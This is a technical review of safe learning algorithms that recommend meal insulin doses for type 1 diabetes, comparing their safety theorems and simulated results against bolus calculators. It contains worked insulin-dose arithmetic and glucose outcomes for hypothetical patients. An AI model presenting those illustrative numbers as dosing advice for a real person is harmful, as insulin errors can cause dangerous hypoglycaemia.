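β = 2L² + 300γ (log(n/δ))³

where n is the number of the meal and γ measures how much the results so far could have revealed about f. At the tenth meal, with δ at 5% and γ at only 1, the interval extends more than 200 standard deviations on each side. No new dose could pass such a test, so a working calculator would need a far smaller multiplier, which Theorem 1 does not cover.

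Theorem 2 bounds the regret of TACO without safety limits, for any fixed sequence of meals. With high probability, the total over N meals is at most

√(C × N × β × γ)

where C depends only on the noise. The reasoning is simple. When the interval of the recommended dose contains both the target and the true result, the two cannot be further apart than the width of the interval, and intervals narrow as results accumulate. The average distance from the target falls towards zero as long as γ grows more slowly than √N.

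Theorem 3 adds the safety limits, but only for a single context, meaning the same amount of carbohydrate and starting glucose at every meal. The bound has the same form as before, plus a constant equal to the highest possible glucose level times a fixed number of meals. The constant accounts for the meals before the best dose enters the safe set (three in the example).

This theorem also requires a safe path, an unbroken range of doses between a seed dose and the best dose that all keep glucose inside the limits with some margin. This condition is easy to meet for insulin, because if glucose only falls as the dose rises, every dose between 4 and 5 units will leave it between 110 and 160. A seed that leaves glucose right at a limit would still not meet the condition, because it has no margin.

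The restriction to one context matters more, because people's meals and starting glucose levels vary. Demirel and colleagues say that a bound for mixed meals would need further assumptions about how contexts arrive. A meal that someone eats twice a year may never provide enough results to widen its own safe set, and the theorem does not establish how much results from other meals can help. In their simulations, however, experience with different meals sped up learning. The safety guarantee in Theorem 1 still covers changing contexts.

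### Interior-point Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function using a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle use two Gaussian processes. One predicts a penalty that adds up how far glucose strays over the six hours after a meal, with low and high readings weighted differently. The other predicts the safety margin, which is the lowest sensor reading after the peak minus 70 and must not fall below zero.

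This constraint also catches the late lows that a single reading at 150 minutes can miss.

The method recommends the dose d that minimises

A(d) − τ × ln(m(d))

Here A(d) is an optimistic estimate of the penalty, the predicted value minus a multiple of its uncertainty, so that the algorithm can still choose doses whose effects are uncertain. m(d) is a cautious estimate of the safety margin, the predicted margin minus a multiple of its uncertainty. The logarithm acts as a barrier because −ln(m(d)) grows without limit as m(d) approaches zero, so no reduction in penalty can justify a dose at the very edge of the safe range. The logarithm is undefined when m(d) is negative, which excludes those doses. The name "barrier" comes from interior-point methods in numerical optimisation, which use the same device to stay inside the permitted region.

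How far the barrier keeps doses from the edge depends on the constant τ. If each mg/dL of margin given up lowers A by s, the formula is smallest at a margin of τ/s. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's insulin tests set τ to 0.1, which gives a margin of 10 mg/dL if s is 0.01 but only 1 mg/dL if s is 0.1. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the allowance for uncertainty inside m(d). A related method applies the logarithm to the predicted margin without that allowance, and in Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's comparison it caused severe hypoglycaemia on its second dose.

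The safety theorem resembles ESCADA's. If the first dose is safe and the intervals contain the true margin with probability at least 1 − δ, every recommended dose is safe with at least that probability. The multiplier on the standard deviation is much smaller, however:

B + v√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where B is the bound on the norm and v is the size of the noise. With γ at 1 and δ at 5%, this is B + 3.2v. Because ESCADA makes similar assumptions about f, the same formula could probably replace its own. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle do not give a regret bound.

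The method needs no carbohydrate ratio (CR) or correction factor (CF) because it learns the dose directly from the results. *Safe and Personalized Meal Bolus Calculator for Type-1 Diabetes Using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), a journal article on the contextual form of the method, emphasises that the method also needs no past clinical data. With no upper glucose limit, a tiny dose can serve as the seed for everyone. Every virtual patient in the insulin tests started with 0.5 units, which would leave the person in the example with a glucose level of 335 mg/dL.

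The first version handled one repeated meal of 80 grams. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022) added meal size and current glucose level as context in *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization*. If no dose has a positive cautious margin in the current context, as may happen at the first very large dinner, the software returns to the known safe dose.

This version also minimizes the highest glucose level after the meal instead of the penalty. This makes the barrier more important, because a little more insulin nearly always lowers the peak. Minimizing the peak alone would keep raising the dose, and only the barrier and the allowance for uncertainty limit it. The final dose can therefore leave the lowest reading not far above 70. In simulation, glucose dipped slightly below 70 after a few meals.

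### Assumptions, seeds and repeatability

| | SALE-LTS | ESCADA | Interior-point method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weighted sum of inputs | One Gaussian process | Two Gaussian processes |
| Glucose limits | 70 and 180 mg/dL at 150 minutes | 70 and 180 mg/dL at 150 minutes | 70 mg/dL over six hours |
| Values to supply | Noise size, bounds on inputs and weights | Noise variance, kernel, smoothness bound | Noise size, kernels, smoothness bound, τ |
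| Seed | Calculator dose for each meal | Calculator dose for each context | One very small dose |
| Same advice if asked twice | No | Yes (no with STS) | Yes, with the penalty estimate above |
| Regret bound with safety limits | Changing meals | One repeated meal | None |

SALE-LTS has the strongest regret guarantee because it makes the strongest assumption about the shape of the response. The Gaussian-process methods can follow a curve, but they need a bound on the norm of f, which has no obvious clinical meaning. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that it is unclear how to derive such a bound in practice. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), numerical experiments confirm that an invalid bound leads to significant safety violations.

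The 2024 paper proposes LoSBO, an alternative that judges safety from a maximum slope and a limit on measurement error, much as in the calculation that led from 4 units to 5. A clinician can at least discuss a maximum slope, since it is an upper limit on CF. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that both numbers are also unknown, and that estimating a slope is about as hard as estimating a norm. It instead estimates the norm from the data, deliberately on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the assumption about the noise but still needs a known norm. All of these methods still need a seed, a set of settings already known to be safe, and so does *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), which calculates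 its intervals in a new way.

A clinician could compromise between the two kinds of seed by starting the interior-point method at, say, half the calculator's dose. In the example, a calculator with the correct settings recommends 5 units, and starting at 2.5 units would leave glucose at 235 mg/dL instead of 335.

Demirel and colleagues point out that STS can recommend different doses for the same meal and history, and that doctors regard unexplained variation in treatment as undesirable. A person who dislikes the first recommendation could also keep asking until a larger one appeared. An app could prevent this by storing the random draw for each meal. Even then, it would be hard to explain why two identical dinners led to different doses.

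Computing time and memory are unlikely to determine which algorithm to use. SALE-LTS stores one small matrix, 3 × 3 in the insulin problem, regardless of the number of past meals. ESCADA's computing time grows with n³ and its memory with n², where n is the number of past meals. After a year of three meals a day, n³ is about 1.3 billion, which would take an ordinary processor a few seconds at most. After ten years, ESCADA's matrix would take up about a gigabyte. The interior-point method needs roughly twice as much time and memory as ESCADA because it updates two models. Discarding data from old meals would keep both methods fast.

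## Do safe bandits beat calculators in simulated patients?

Demirel and colleagues tested both of their algorithms on the 30 virtual patients of the UVA/Padova simulator (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children). Both kept glucose closer to the target than a standard calculator did, with fewer lows. The advantage was large when the calculator had poor settings and small when someone had tuned it. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle ran the interior-point method on the ten virtual adults but did not compare it with a calculator.

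### SALE-LTS and a tuned calculator

For the SALE-LTS experiment, Demirel and colleagues drew 30 meals at random, with 20 to 80 grams of carbohydrate and a starting glucose of 100 to 150 mg/dL. Every patient went through the same 30 meals 15 times, and the algorithm updated its estimates after each one. Each patient received 450 doses, equal to about five months of meals, for a total of 13,500 doses. SALE-LTS took its seed doses from a calculator tuned to each patient. The researchers also ran LE-LTS, the same algorithm without safety limits.

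| Method | Glucose after meals (mean ± SD) | Below 70 | Above 180 | LBGI | HBGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned calculator | 123.0 ± 17.5 mg/dL | 0.2% | 0% | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| LE-LTS | 110.1 ± 19.8 mg/dL | 2.26% | 0.86% | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| SALE-LTS | 114.9 ± 9.9 mg/dL | 0.059% | 0.007% | 0.19 | 0.30 |

SALE-LTS caused about 8 lows, the calculator about 27 and LE-LTS about 305. SALE-LTS therefore caused one fewer low than the calculator in roughly 700 meals, or about eight months of meals for one person. The calculator caused so few lows that no method could have prevented many more than SALE-LTS did. SALE-LTS had a clearer advantage in the scatter of glucose, which it cut by almost half.

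The first round shows why the limits matter. In those 30 meals, or about ten days, 19.0% of the doses from LE-LTS led to glucose below 70 mg/dL, an average of nearly six lows per patient, and another 5.4% led to glucose above 180. SALE-LTS had roughly one low among the 900 first-round doses, and the calculator had two. More than half of all the lows from LE-LTS occurred in this round, but its rate of lows in the later rounds was still about 1%, five times the calculator's.

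### ESCADA with good and bad seeds

Demirel and colleagues tested ESCADA in two settings. In the single-meal setting, a patient ate the same meal 15 times in a row, and the algorithm started from scratch for the next meal. In the mixed-meal setting, 30 meals alternated as in the SALE-LTS experiment. The seed doses came from either a calculator whose settings sometimes failed or one the researchers tuned by hand for each patient. In the table, Thompson sampling is STS without its safety limits.

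| Method | Meals | Glucose after meals (mean ± SD) | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned calculator | Either | 144.0 ± 39.5 mg/dL | 6.14% | 14.3% |
| Tuned calculator | Either | 123.7 ± 18.1 mg/dL | 0.21% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | Single | 119.8 ± 42.2 mg/dL | 2.16% | 4.6% |
| ESCADA, untuned seed | Single | 122.2 ± 20.0 mg/dL | 0.31% | 1.5% |
| ESCADA, tuned seed | Single | 116.1 ± 12.5 mg/dL | 0.07% | 0.2% |
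| GP-UCB, best of three rewards | Mixed | 111.0 ± 32.6 mg/dL | 6.48% | 2.2% |
| Thompson sampling | Mixed | 112.4 ± 14.4 mg/dL | 1.07% | 0.3% |
| STS, untuned seed | Mixed | 116.5 ± 12.5 mg/dL | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| ESCADA, untuned seed | Mixed | 116.9 ± 13.1 mg/dL | 0.05% | 0.6% |

Seeded with the untuned calculator, ESCADA reduced lows in the single-meal setting from about 829 to 42. The safety theorem does not apply here because some seed doses were unsafe. ESCADA still improved on them because a bad result pushes the next recommendation away from the dose that caused it.

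ESCADA produced about 9 lows, compared with about 28 for the tuned calculator. However, it also produced about 27 highs, while the tuned calculator produced none. Overall, more of ESCADA's doses ended outside the limits (about 36, compared with 28). Having fewer lows may still be worth the extra highs, but ESCADA didn't do better on every measure.

ESCADA did best with mixed meals. It started from the untuned calculator and had about seven lows in 13,500 doses, fewer than the tuned calculator, though it also had about 80 highs. It needed no manual tuning, which would be valuable to someone with old settings. Part of the improvement over the single-meal setting comes from the experiment's design, because the algorithm had to start learning from scratch only 30 times with mixed meals, once per patient, compared with 900 times in the single-meal setting.

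The safety limits cut Thompson sampling's rate of lows with mixed meals from 1.07% to 0.07%. They made little difference to TACO, whose rate was already low without them. GP-UCB did far worse than either, even with its best reward formula, for the reasons given earlier.

### Where the lows occurred

Demirel and colleagues also give the single-meal results by age group. Neither ESCADA nor either calculator caused lows in adults or adolescents, but the untuned calculator caused lows after 18.4% of the children's meals. One unit of insulin lowers a small child's glucose much further than an adult's, so the same error in a setting does more harm. The hypoglycaemia comparison between ESCADA and the calculators therefore depends entirely on ten virtual children.

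The tuned calculator's average rate of lows depends mostly on one child. Across the 30 patients, the rate averaged 0.21% with a standard deviation of 1.0%, which is possible only if a single child had at least two-thirds of the lows. A calculator with fixed settings also gives the same dose each time a meal is repeated, so one bad dose can count 15 times. Two meals that always led to lows would account for 30 of them, about as many as the calculator had, while a learner that corrected each dose after its first low would have two.

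In a further test, the researchers raised the children's target from 112.5 to 125 mg/dL. This removed all of the tuned calculator's lows in children and left it with no highs, while average glucose rose by only 6 mg/dL. ESCADA started from those doses, but its learning led to lows after about 0.1% of meals and highs after 0.6%, or roughly 5 and 27 of 4,500 meals.

All the seed doses gave safe results, but about 30 later doses did not. Noise in the readings, which the safety theorem does not cover, could explain some of these unsafe results. The more likely reason is that a working version has to use narrower intervals than the theorem requires.

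### Clinicians given the same data

Demirel and colleagues also compared SALE-LTS with clinicians on five virtual patients. For each patient, the clinicians saw 20 past results (the carbohydrate, starting glucose, dose and glucose afterwards) and chose doses for 20 new meals. SALE-LTS received the same 20 results and did not update during the test. The calculator in this comparison was untuned.

| Method | Average glucose | 70 to 180 | Above 180 | Below 70 | LBGI |
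|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 158.2 mg/dL | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0.001 |
| Clinicians | 176.4 mg/dL | 59% | 41% | 0% | 0.002 |
| SALE-LTS | 146.8 mg/dL | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0.046 |

A larger share of SALE-LTS's doses than the calculator's were safe, but its low blood glucose index (LBGI) was 0.046, 46 times the calculator's. Over 100 meals, ten harmless readings near 100 mg/dL could produce that value, and no patient's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL. The LBGI rose because SALE-LTS brought glucose closer to the target, while the calculator left it much too high.

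In a real patient the shift could matter more. If glucose after meals had a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, about 1.4% of results would fall below 70 with an average of 158, and 2.7% with an average of 147. The experiment is too small to detect such a change, because even with no lows in 100 meals, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

The clinicians' results probably reflect caution more than poor judgement. They had 20 rows of numbers for a patient they could not question, and they knew that an overdose is worse than an underdose. Their doses caused no lows and many highs, as expected if they left a safety margin. SALE-LTS, by contrast, had explicit limits and a target.

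The ESCADA comparison had the same format, with five virtual adults and one clinical dietitian from an Istanbul hospital. Demirel and colleagues report that the dietitian's doses did slightly worse than the calculator's and that ESCADA's did clearly better than both. In both tests, the algorithm chose its doses using a completed dataset, so the tests measure how well it can learn from 20 results but provide little evidence about whether it explores safely.

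### Interior-point optimisation from half a unit

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle tested the interior-point method without using a calculator as a starting point or a comparison. They gave each of the ten virtual adults the same 80-gram meal up to 15 times, starting with 0.5 units of insulin and allowing any dose up to 20 units. The method found the best dose within five meals in all ten patients (about 6 units for the first patient). Some noisy sensor readings dropped below 70 mg/dL, but the true glucose level never did.

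For comparison, Krishnamoorthy and Doyle ran a method that enforces the limit less strictly. It multiplies each dose's score by the estimated probability that the dose is safe. A dose that is probably unsafe can still be chosen if its potential benefit is large enough, and early in learning the estimated probability may be badly wrong. In the first patient, this method tried doses that they judged would have killed a real person. An extension of SafeOpt, which excludes unsafe doses, performed about as well as their own method. For this problem, it seems to matter little which method is used, as long as it rules out doses it cannot show to be safe.

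Five meals is fast, but all five were the same. In a second experiment, Krishnamoorthy and Doyle simulated ten patients for three weeks, with three meals a day of randomly varying size. Glucose went just below 70 mg/dL on five of the 210 patient-days, three in one patient and two in another, and never below 54. This rate is low, but it is not directly comparable with the rates for SALE-LTS and ESCADA, because this experiment followed glucose all day and included no children.

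*Safe and Personalized Meal Bolus Calculator for Type-1 Diabetes Using Bayesian Optimization* also tests the method on 50 virtual patients based on a different mathematical model, the Hovorka model, and reports that it again learned the best doses quickly and safely. This makes it less likely that the earlier results depended on peculiarities of the first model.

These experiments are good evidence that software can learn meal doses without a calculator's settings. They don't show whether someone who already has a reasonable calculator would benefit. That person would have to accept very high glucose after the first few meals to get better doses later.

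### Was the calculator a fair opponent?

Demirel and colleagues' learners start from the calculator's own doses, so the experiments compare a calculator with the same calculator plus 450 opportunities to correct it. In the SALE-LTS experiment, the learner also benefited from settings that someone had tuned for each patient. The results are much more informative about whether to add learning to an existing calculator than about which of the two would do better alone.

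The design also makes learning easier because each meal returns every 30 meals with the same carbohydrate and starting glucose, unlike real meals. The patients' needs also stayed the same over the months. In *SALE LTS*, the code released with the paper, Demirel describes saving the simulator's outputs for combinations of patient, meal and dose, so a saved output is the same in round 15 as in round 1. Steady needs help the calculator too, since its settings never go out of date.

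A less obvious problem is that the researchers tuned the settings to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL but scored every method on its distance from a target of 112.5 mg/dL. A calculator can easily keep glucose in that range while missing the target after every meal, as it did in the virtual adults. The next table uses the single-meal results with tuned seeds. "Typical distance" is the root mean square distance from the target, which combines the average error with the scatter.

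| Age group | Calculator's average glucose | Calculator's typical distance | Without its average error | ESCADA's typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 134.7 mg/dL | 25 mg/dL | 12 mg/dL | 11 mg/dL |
| Adolescents | 122.7 mg/dL | 20 mg/dL | 17 mg/dL | 11 mg/dL |
| Children | 113.8 mg/dL | 18 mg/dL | 18 mg/dL | 17 mg/dL |

In adults, the calculator left glucose 22 mg/dL too high on average. Slightly more insulin at every meal would have removed that error and nearly all of ESCADA's advantage. In adolescents, the same correction would have closed about a third of the gap. Some of the remaining variation probably comes from the calculator leaving glucose too high in one adolescent and too low in another, which retuning it for each patient would also fix. In children, ESCADA had little advantage.

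The timing of the reading may have made the calculator look worse than it was. Demirel and colleagues scored glucose at 150 minutes, when it can still be above target after a correct dose. The calculator's average of 134.7 in adults may therefore have been closer to right than the scoring suggests. If a learner brought that average down but caused low glucose later, the experiment would not have counted it.

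### Would retuning the calculator do as well?

For SALE-LTS, algebra gives much of the answer. Its prediction of glucose is the weighted sum

a × carbohydrate + b × current glucose − c × dose

where a, b and c are the weights it learns. Setting this equal to the target T and solving for the dose gives

dose = carbohydrate / (c/a) + (current glucose − T/b) / (c/b)

This is the standard calculator formula without insulin on board. CR is c/a, CF is c/b, and the calculator's target is T/b. With the weights from the earlier example (a = 5, b = 1 and c = 50), CR is 10 and CF is 50. Whatever weights SALE-LTS learns, a standard calculator with three suitable settings would give the same dose, apart from the random perturbation and the safety limits. Once the weights had settled, a calculator with the matching settings should have come close to SALE-LTS's scatter of 9.9 mg/dL, so the hand-tuned calculator's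 17.5 is a result of its settings rather than its formula.

ESCADA can follow curved responses that no calculator setting would reproduce, but there is little sign that this helped in the simulator. Its scatter with mixed meals was 13.1 mg/dL, no better than the linear algorithm's, though ESCADA had worse seeds and the meals were drawn separately for the two experiments.

A calculator can't collect the data needed to retune it, because it always gives the same dose for a given meal and starting glucose. SALE-LTS varies the dose, so it can estimate the effect of insulin directly. A simpler method is to assume a value for that effect and adjust the dose after each result. Suppose glucose ends 40 mg/dL too high, and the software assumes that one unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. It adds 0.8 units at the next such meal. If one unit really lowers this person's glucose by 80 mg/dL, glucose then ends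 24 mg/dL too low, and after the next adjustment it ends about 14 mg/dL too high. The errors shrink even though the assumed value is wrong. They would grow if one unit lowered glucose by more than twice the assumed amount, so this method needs its own safety limits.

Engineers call this kind of adjustment run-to-run control. Herrero, Pesl and colleagues built it into a smartphone calculator, together with case-based reasoning, which reuses solutions from similar past situations. Their system keeps the ordinary formula and periodically adjusts its settings using sensor data. They tested it in the UVA/Padova simulator and judged the approach valid. Retuning software has also been tested in people. In the randomised trial *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, the algorithm updated basal doses and either carbohydrate ratios or fixed meal doses once a week.

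No published study appears to have compared such a retuned calculator with SALE-LTS or ESCADA on the same virtual patients, with the same meals and the same record of results. So far, the simulations support learning from past meals much more strongly than they support using a bandit algorithm to do it.

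## Do the guarantees and simulated results carry over to patients?

A bandit algorithm that works in virtual patients may work less well in real ones, whose insulin needs change and whose meal records contain mistakes. The safety theorems for ESCADA and SALE-LTS depend on conditions that a simulation can meet by design, but each of them can fail in daily life. The software may then recommend a dangerous dose that it has classed as safe.

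### Seed doses that are not safe

ESCADA's safety proof assumes that every seed dose is safe, so its guarantee no longer holds if even one is unsafe. A calculator that only just meets Demirel and colleagues' tuning standard of 99% safe doses would give a person who eats three times a day an unsafe seed about once a month.

ESCADA could not recover from an unsafe seed if its rules were applied strictly. Suppose the calculator's dose is the only seed for a meal and leaves glucose at 200 mg/dL. Any interval that contains the true value extends to at least 200, so no neighbouring dose can pass a test with an upper limit of 180, and the software would recommend the same dose every time. In the simulations, however, Demirel and colleagues found that ESCADA moved from unsafe seeds to safe doses. The version they ran probably admitted doses more freely than the theorem allows, perhaps because its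 intervals were too narrow to contain the true glucose level. The recovery is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees it in a patient.

SALE-LTS can recover because it evaluates each dose by its own interval, regardless of how far the dose is from a seed. But it never removes the seed from its options, so it can still return to an unsafe seed.

In the virtual children, raising the untuned calculator's glucose target from 112.5 to 125 mg/dL cut its rate of lows from 18.4% to 10.1% but increased its rate of highs from 14.0% to 27.2%. The calculator was giving some doses that were far too large and others that were far too small, so no single change of target can correct both. Starting from a tiny dose, as the interior-point method does, avoids early lows but leads to very high glucose.

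A clinician could also check the calculator against the person's past meals before turning on the learning algorithm. However, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% requires about 300 meals without a failure, or 100 days of records at three meals a day.

### Insulin needs that change

Both algorithms assume that the same meal and dose always produce the same average glucose level. The person in the earlier example needs 5 units to end at 110 mg/dL after a 50-gram meal. If they take up regular exercise after 90 such meals, one unit might lower their glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 50, and the usual 5 units would leave them at 60 mg/dL.

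The table shows what a model that averages past results would predict for 5 units after ten of these lows. The intervals extend two standard errors on each side, and individual results have a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL.

| Results the model uses | Predicted glucose | Interval | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 105 mg/dL | 99 to 111 mg/dL | 60 mg/dL |
| Last 30 | 93 mg/dL | 82 to 104 mg/dL | 60 mg/dL |
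| Last 10 | 60 mg/dL | 41 to 79 mg/dL | 60 mg/dL |

With all 100 results, the model would still class 5 units as safe and close to ideal. The lows would not increase the model's uncertainty, because in both ESCADA and SALE-LTS the width of the interval depends on which meals and doses the person has had, not on the glucose levels that followed. Ten results that contradict the prediction would therefore narrow the interval as much as ten that confirm it.

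Discarding old results or giving them less weight lets the algorithm adjust faster but makes its estimates noisier. Keeping a formal guarantee would also require a bound on how fast the person's response can change, which is another unknown.

The software could instead check for results far from its predictions. If it predicted 110 mg/dL and three results in a row were 60, their average would be almost three standard errors below the prediction, so a simple check could raise an alarm within about a day. Returning to the seed doses might not help, because the calculator's settings would also date from before the change.

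### Noise, smoothness and the width of the intervals

ESCADA needs the noise variance in advance. If the software is set to use a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL but the true value is 30, its intervals are three times too narrow. An interval meant to extend two standard errors on each side would then contain the true average only about half the time.

This condition is easier to check than the others, because about 30 results can estimate the standard deviation to within roughly 25%. But the theorem also assumes that the errors at different meals are independent. During a three-day infection, glucose may run high after nine meals in a row, and averaging those results won't remove the shared error.

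A smoothness bound that is too low is especially dangerous for small children. Suppose a child's seed dose leaves glucose at 100 mg/dL, with an interval of 90 to 110. If the bound is set at 60 mg/dL per unit, the software will allow a dose a third of a unit larger. If one unit actually lowers this child's glucose by 200 mg/dL, the larger dose will leave it at about 33 mg/dL. The methods described earlier that estimate the bound from data or replace it with a maximum slope reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

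The experiments almost certainly used narrower intervals than the theorem requires. The appendices to Demirel and colleagues' paper list the software library, the processor and the running time (under four hours), but not the multiplier β. Demirel's guide to the released code does not include it either.

With the theorem's very wide intervals, ESCADA would have repeated the calculator's advice, but in the simulations it did much better than the calculator. The researchers must therefore have used far narrower intervals, unless they assumed almost noise-free readings. The low rates of hypoglycaemia in the simulations are thus evidence about a practical version of ESCADA that Theorem 1 does not cover.

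### Mistakes in the meal record

The theorems assume that carbohydrate counts are exact. When counts are wrong, the algorithm learns the average response to meals with a given count, which differs from the response to meals that actually contain that amount. Suppose meals range evenly from 20 to 80 grams, as in the simulations, and counts have a random error with a standard deviation of 12 grams. Meals counted as 20 grams would then contain about 30 grams on average, because a very low count is often an undercount. Similarly, meals counted as 80 grams would average about 70.

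A learned recommender would eventually give insulin for 30 grams whenever the person enters 20. This is reasonable for guesses, but sometimes the person will eat a packaged snack and copy 20 grams from the label. At one unit per 10 grams, they would get one unit too many and end 50 mg/dL below target. Recording whether each count came from a label, a scale or a guess would let the software treat them differently, though it would then have fewer results of each type to learn from.

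Treating a low can corrupt the record even more. Suppose the person takes 6 units for the 50-gram meal, which would bring their blood glucose down to 60 mg/dL. They feel shaky and eat 15 grams of glucose, which raises it by 75, so the reading after the meal is 135. If the software has no record of the 15 grams, it registers a result above the target of 110 and recommends more insulin next time, even though 6 units was already too much.

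Software that examines the whole CGM trace could detect the dip, record the meal as a low and ignore the later reading. Automated delivery causes a similar problem, because the pump may cut basal insulin after too large a bolus. The final reading then reflects both the bolus and the pump's response, and the same bolus could be dangerous on a day when the pump has less basal insulin to withhold.

### Glucose after the 150-minute reading

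Even if the data are recorded perfectly, ESCADA and SALE-LTS learn only from glucose at 150 minutes. If insulin on board declines in a straight line over four hours, 37.5% of the dose is still active then.

Suppose a correct dose leaves the person in the example at 140 mg/dL after 150 minutes and at 110 once the insulin has worn off. An algorithm with a target of 112.5 at 150 minutes would increase the dose to remove the extra 27.5 mg/dL. An added unit eventually lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, but by only 31 in the first 150 minutes, so the algorithm adds about 0.9 units. The 150-minute reading is then on target and adds nothing to the regret, but glucose falls to 66 mg/dL over the next hour and a half. The algorithm's feedback doesn't include this hypoglycaemia.

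The results in simulated adults give a rough idea of how much this could matter. With tuned seeds, ESCADA's average glucose at 150 minutes was 117.7 mg/dL, 17 below the calculator's. On the same four-hour assumption, the extra insulin behind that difference would eventually lower glucose by about 27 mg/dL in total. If the calculator's doses eventually brought average glucose to 110 mg/dL, ESCADA's would bring it to about 83. That average is still safe, but it leaves much less room for variation.

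The interior-point method uses the lowest reading over the following hours, which would catch late lows. But this requires a long stretch without other food or insulin, and many people eat again within six hours. A practical recommender might have to discard overlapping meals or model their combined effect.

The limit applies to the expected response, not to each result, so some lows will occur even if every condition of the theorem holds. A patient could not tell from a few lows whether the guarantee had failed.

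### What the UVA/Padova simulator models

The UVA/Padova simulator is a set of differential equations that model how glucose and insulin move through the body. Carbohydrate passes through the stomach and gut and enters the blood as glucose, which then moves between the blood and tissues. Insulin travels from under the skin to the blood and liver. It increases the tissues' use of glucose and reduces the amount the liver releases. The brain uses glucose at a constant rate, and the kidneys excrete it when its level in the blood is above a threshold. Each virtual patient is a list of values for quantities such as body weight, absorption rates and insulin sensitivity.

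In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing control algorithms for automated insulin delivery, so researchers could go from simulations to studies in people. This did not mean that a dosing method that works in the simulator is safe for patients, although Demirel and colleagues call the simulator "FDA approved". The decision also concerned algorithms that adjust a pump's flow throughout the day and can correct an error within minutes, whereas a bolus recommender acts only at meals.

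For both bandit papers, Demirel and colleagues used simglucose, an open-source Python version of the simulator, and cite a 2009 description of the original model. In that model, a patient's insulin sensitivity stays the same all day. Because real patients' needs change with the time of day, the bandits and a calculator with one set of ratios both had an easier task than they would have in practice.

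The simulator's developers later made it more realistic. A 2014 version improved how it models glucose when glucose is low, which matters for any test that counts hypoglycaemic episodes. A 2018 version extended the model from single meals to whole days and let insulin sensitivity vary between morning, midday and evening.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on these versions, adding exercise, random drift in glucose, sensor errors and mistakes in carbohydrate counting. The counting error has a standard deviation of 10%, or 6 grams for a 60-gram meal, about half the spread that Roversi and colleagues measured in meals of 40 to 60 grams. The paper also doubles the speed of carbohydrate absorption in type 1 patients and cuts insulin's effect by a fifth to make control harder. Its results therefore can't be compared directly with ESCADA's.

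Even this version leaves out much of daily life. It models the effect of carbohydrate on glucose but not that of fat, protein or alcohol, and it represents illness and stress at most as random drift. The virtual patients follow every recommendation that passes the safety rules, and they do not grow, gain weight or go through puberty. The simulator is useful for rejecting methods, since one that harms virtual patients is unlikely to be safe in real ones. Good results are much weaker evidence of how a method would perform outside the simulator.

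### Eight safe policies on unseen patients

The same researchers tested whether safety learned on one virtual patient carries over to another. They trained eight reinforcement-learning algorithms, each designed to keep a measure of risk below a limit during training. Every five minutes, the resulting policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions) could recommend a bolus, a meal or neither. They trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, and for type 1 diabetes and two forms of type 2 treatment. Each policy trained on one virtual patient for five million steps, or nearly 48 years of simulated treatment.

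The researchers then tested each policy, without further learning, on the nine other patients in its group for seven simulated days. The table compares these results with seven-day results for the training patients. The risk index combines the risks of low and high glucose, and the abbreviations in the first column name the training methods.

| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
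|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The researchers looked for a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven methods met both criteria on the training patients, but none met either criterion on unseen patients, where their time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower, or about two to three hours a day. PCPO performed badly on both groups.

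Time in range and the risk index both reflect high as well as low glucose, so the averages do not show how much of the decline came from hypoglycaemia. The table also does not show how well a policy trained on each of the unseen patients would have done. If the original training patients happened to be easier to control, part of the gap would remain even after training on each patient individually. Still, the decline is similar across seven quite different methods, which suggests that the choice of algorithm was not the main cause.

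### A shield that forecasts glucose

As a remedy, the researchers added a shield, software that checks a policy's likeliest actions before the patient receives a recommendation. A neural network, fitted to the patient's recent data, forecasts glucose for the next two hours under each action. If the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield makes that action much less likely but still possible. Below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favours 15 grams of carbohydrate and discourages insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it turns off the forecast check, because small errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

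In type 1 diabetes, the shield changed time in range by −0.2 to +8.1 percentage points, averaging +4.5 across the eight methods. The largest gains, of about 14 points, were in patients with type 2 diabetes who used pumps. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It forced large corrections for high glucose, which caused lows, and then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

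The shield's own safety theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than ε throughout the two hours. Under that assumption, an action whose forecast stays above 70 + ε keeps true glucose above 70 with at least the same probability. The threshold of 80 corresponds to an ε of 10 mg/dL. The average forecast error in the main accuracy test was 2.8 mg/dL, which would make 10 mg/dL a reasonable margin.

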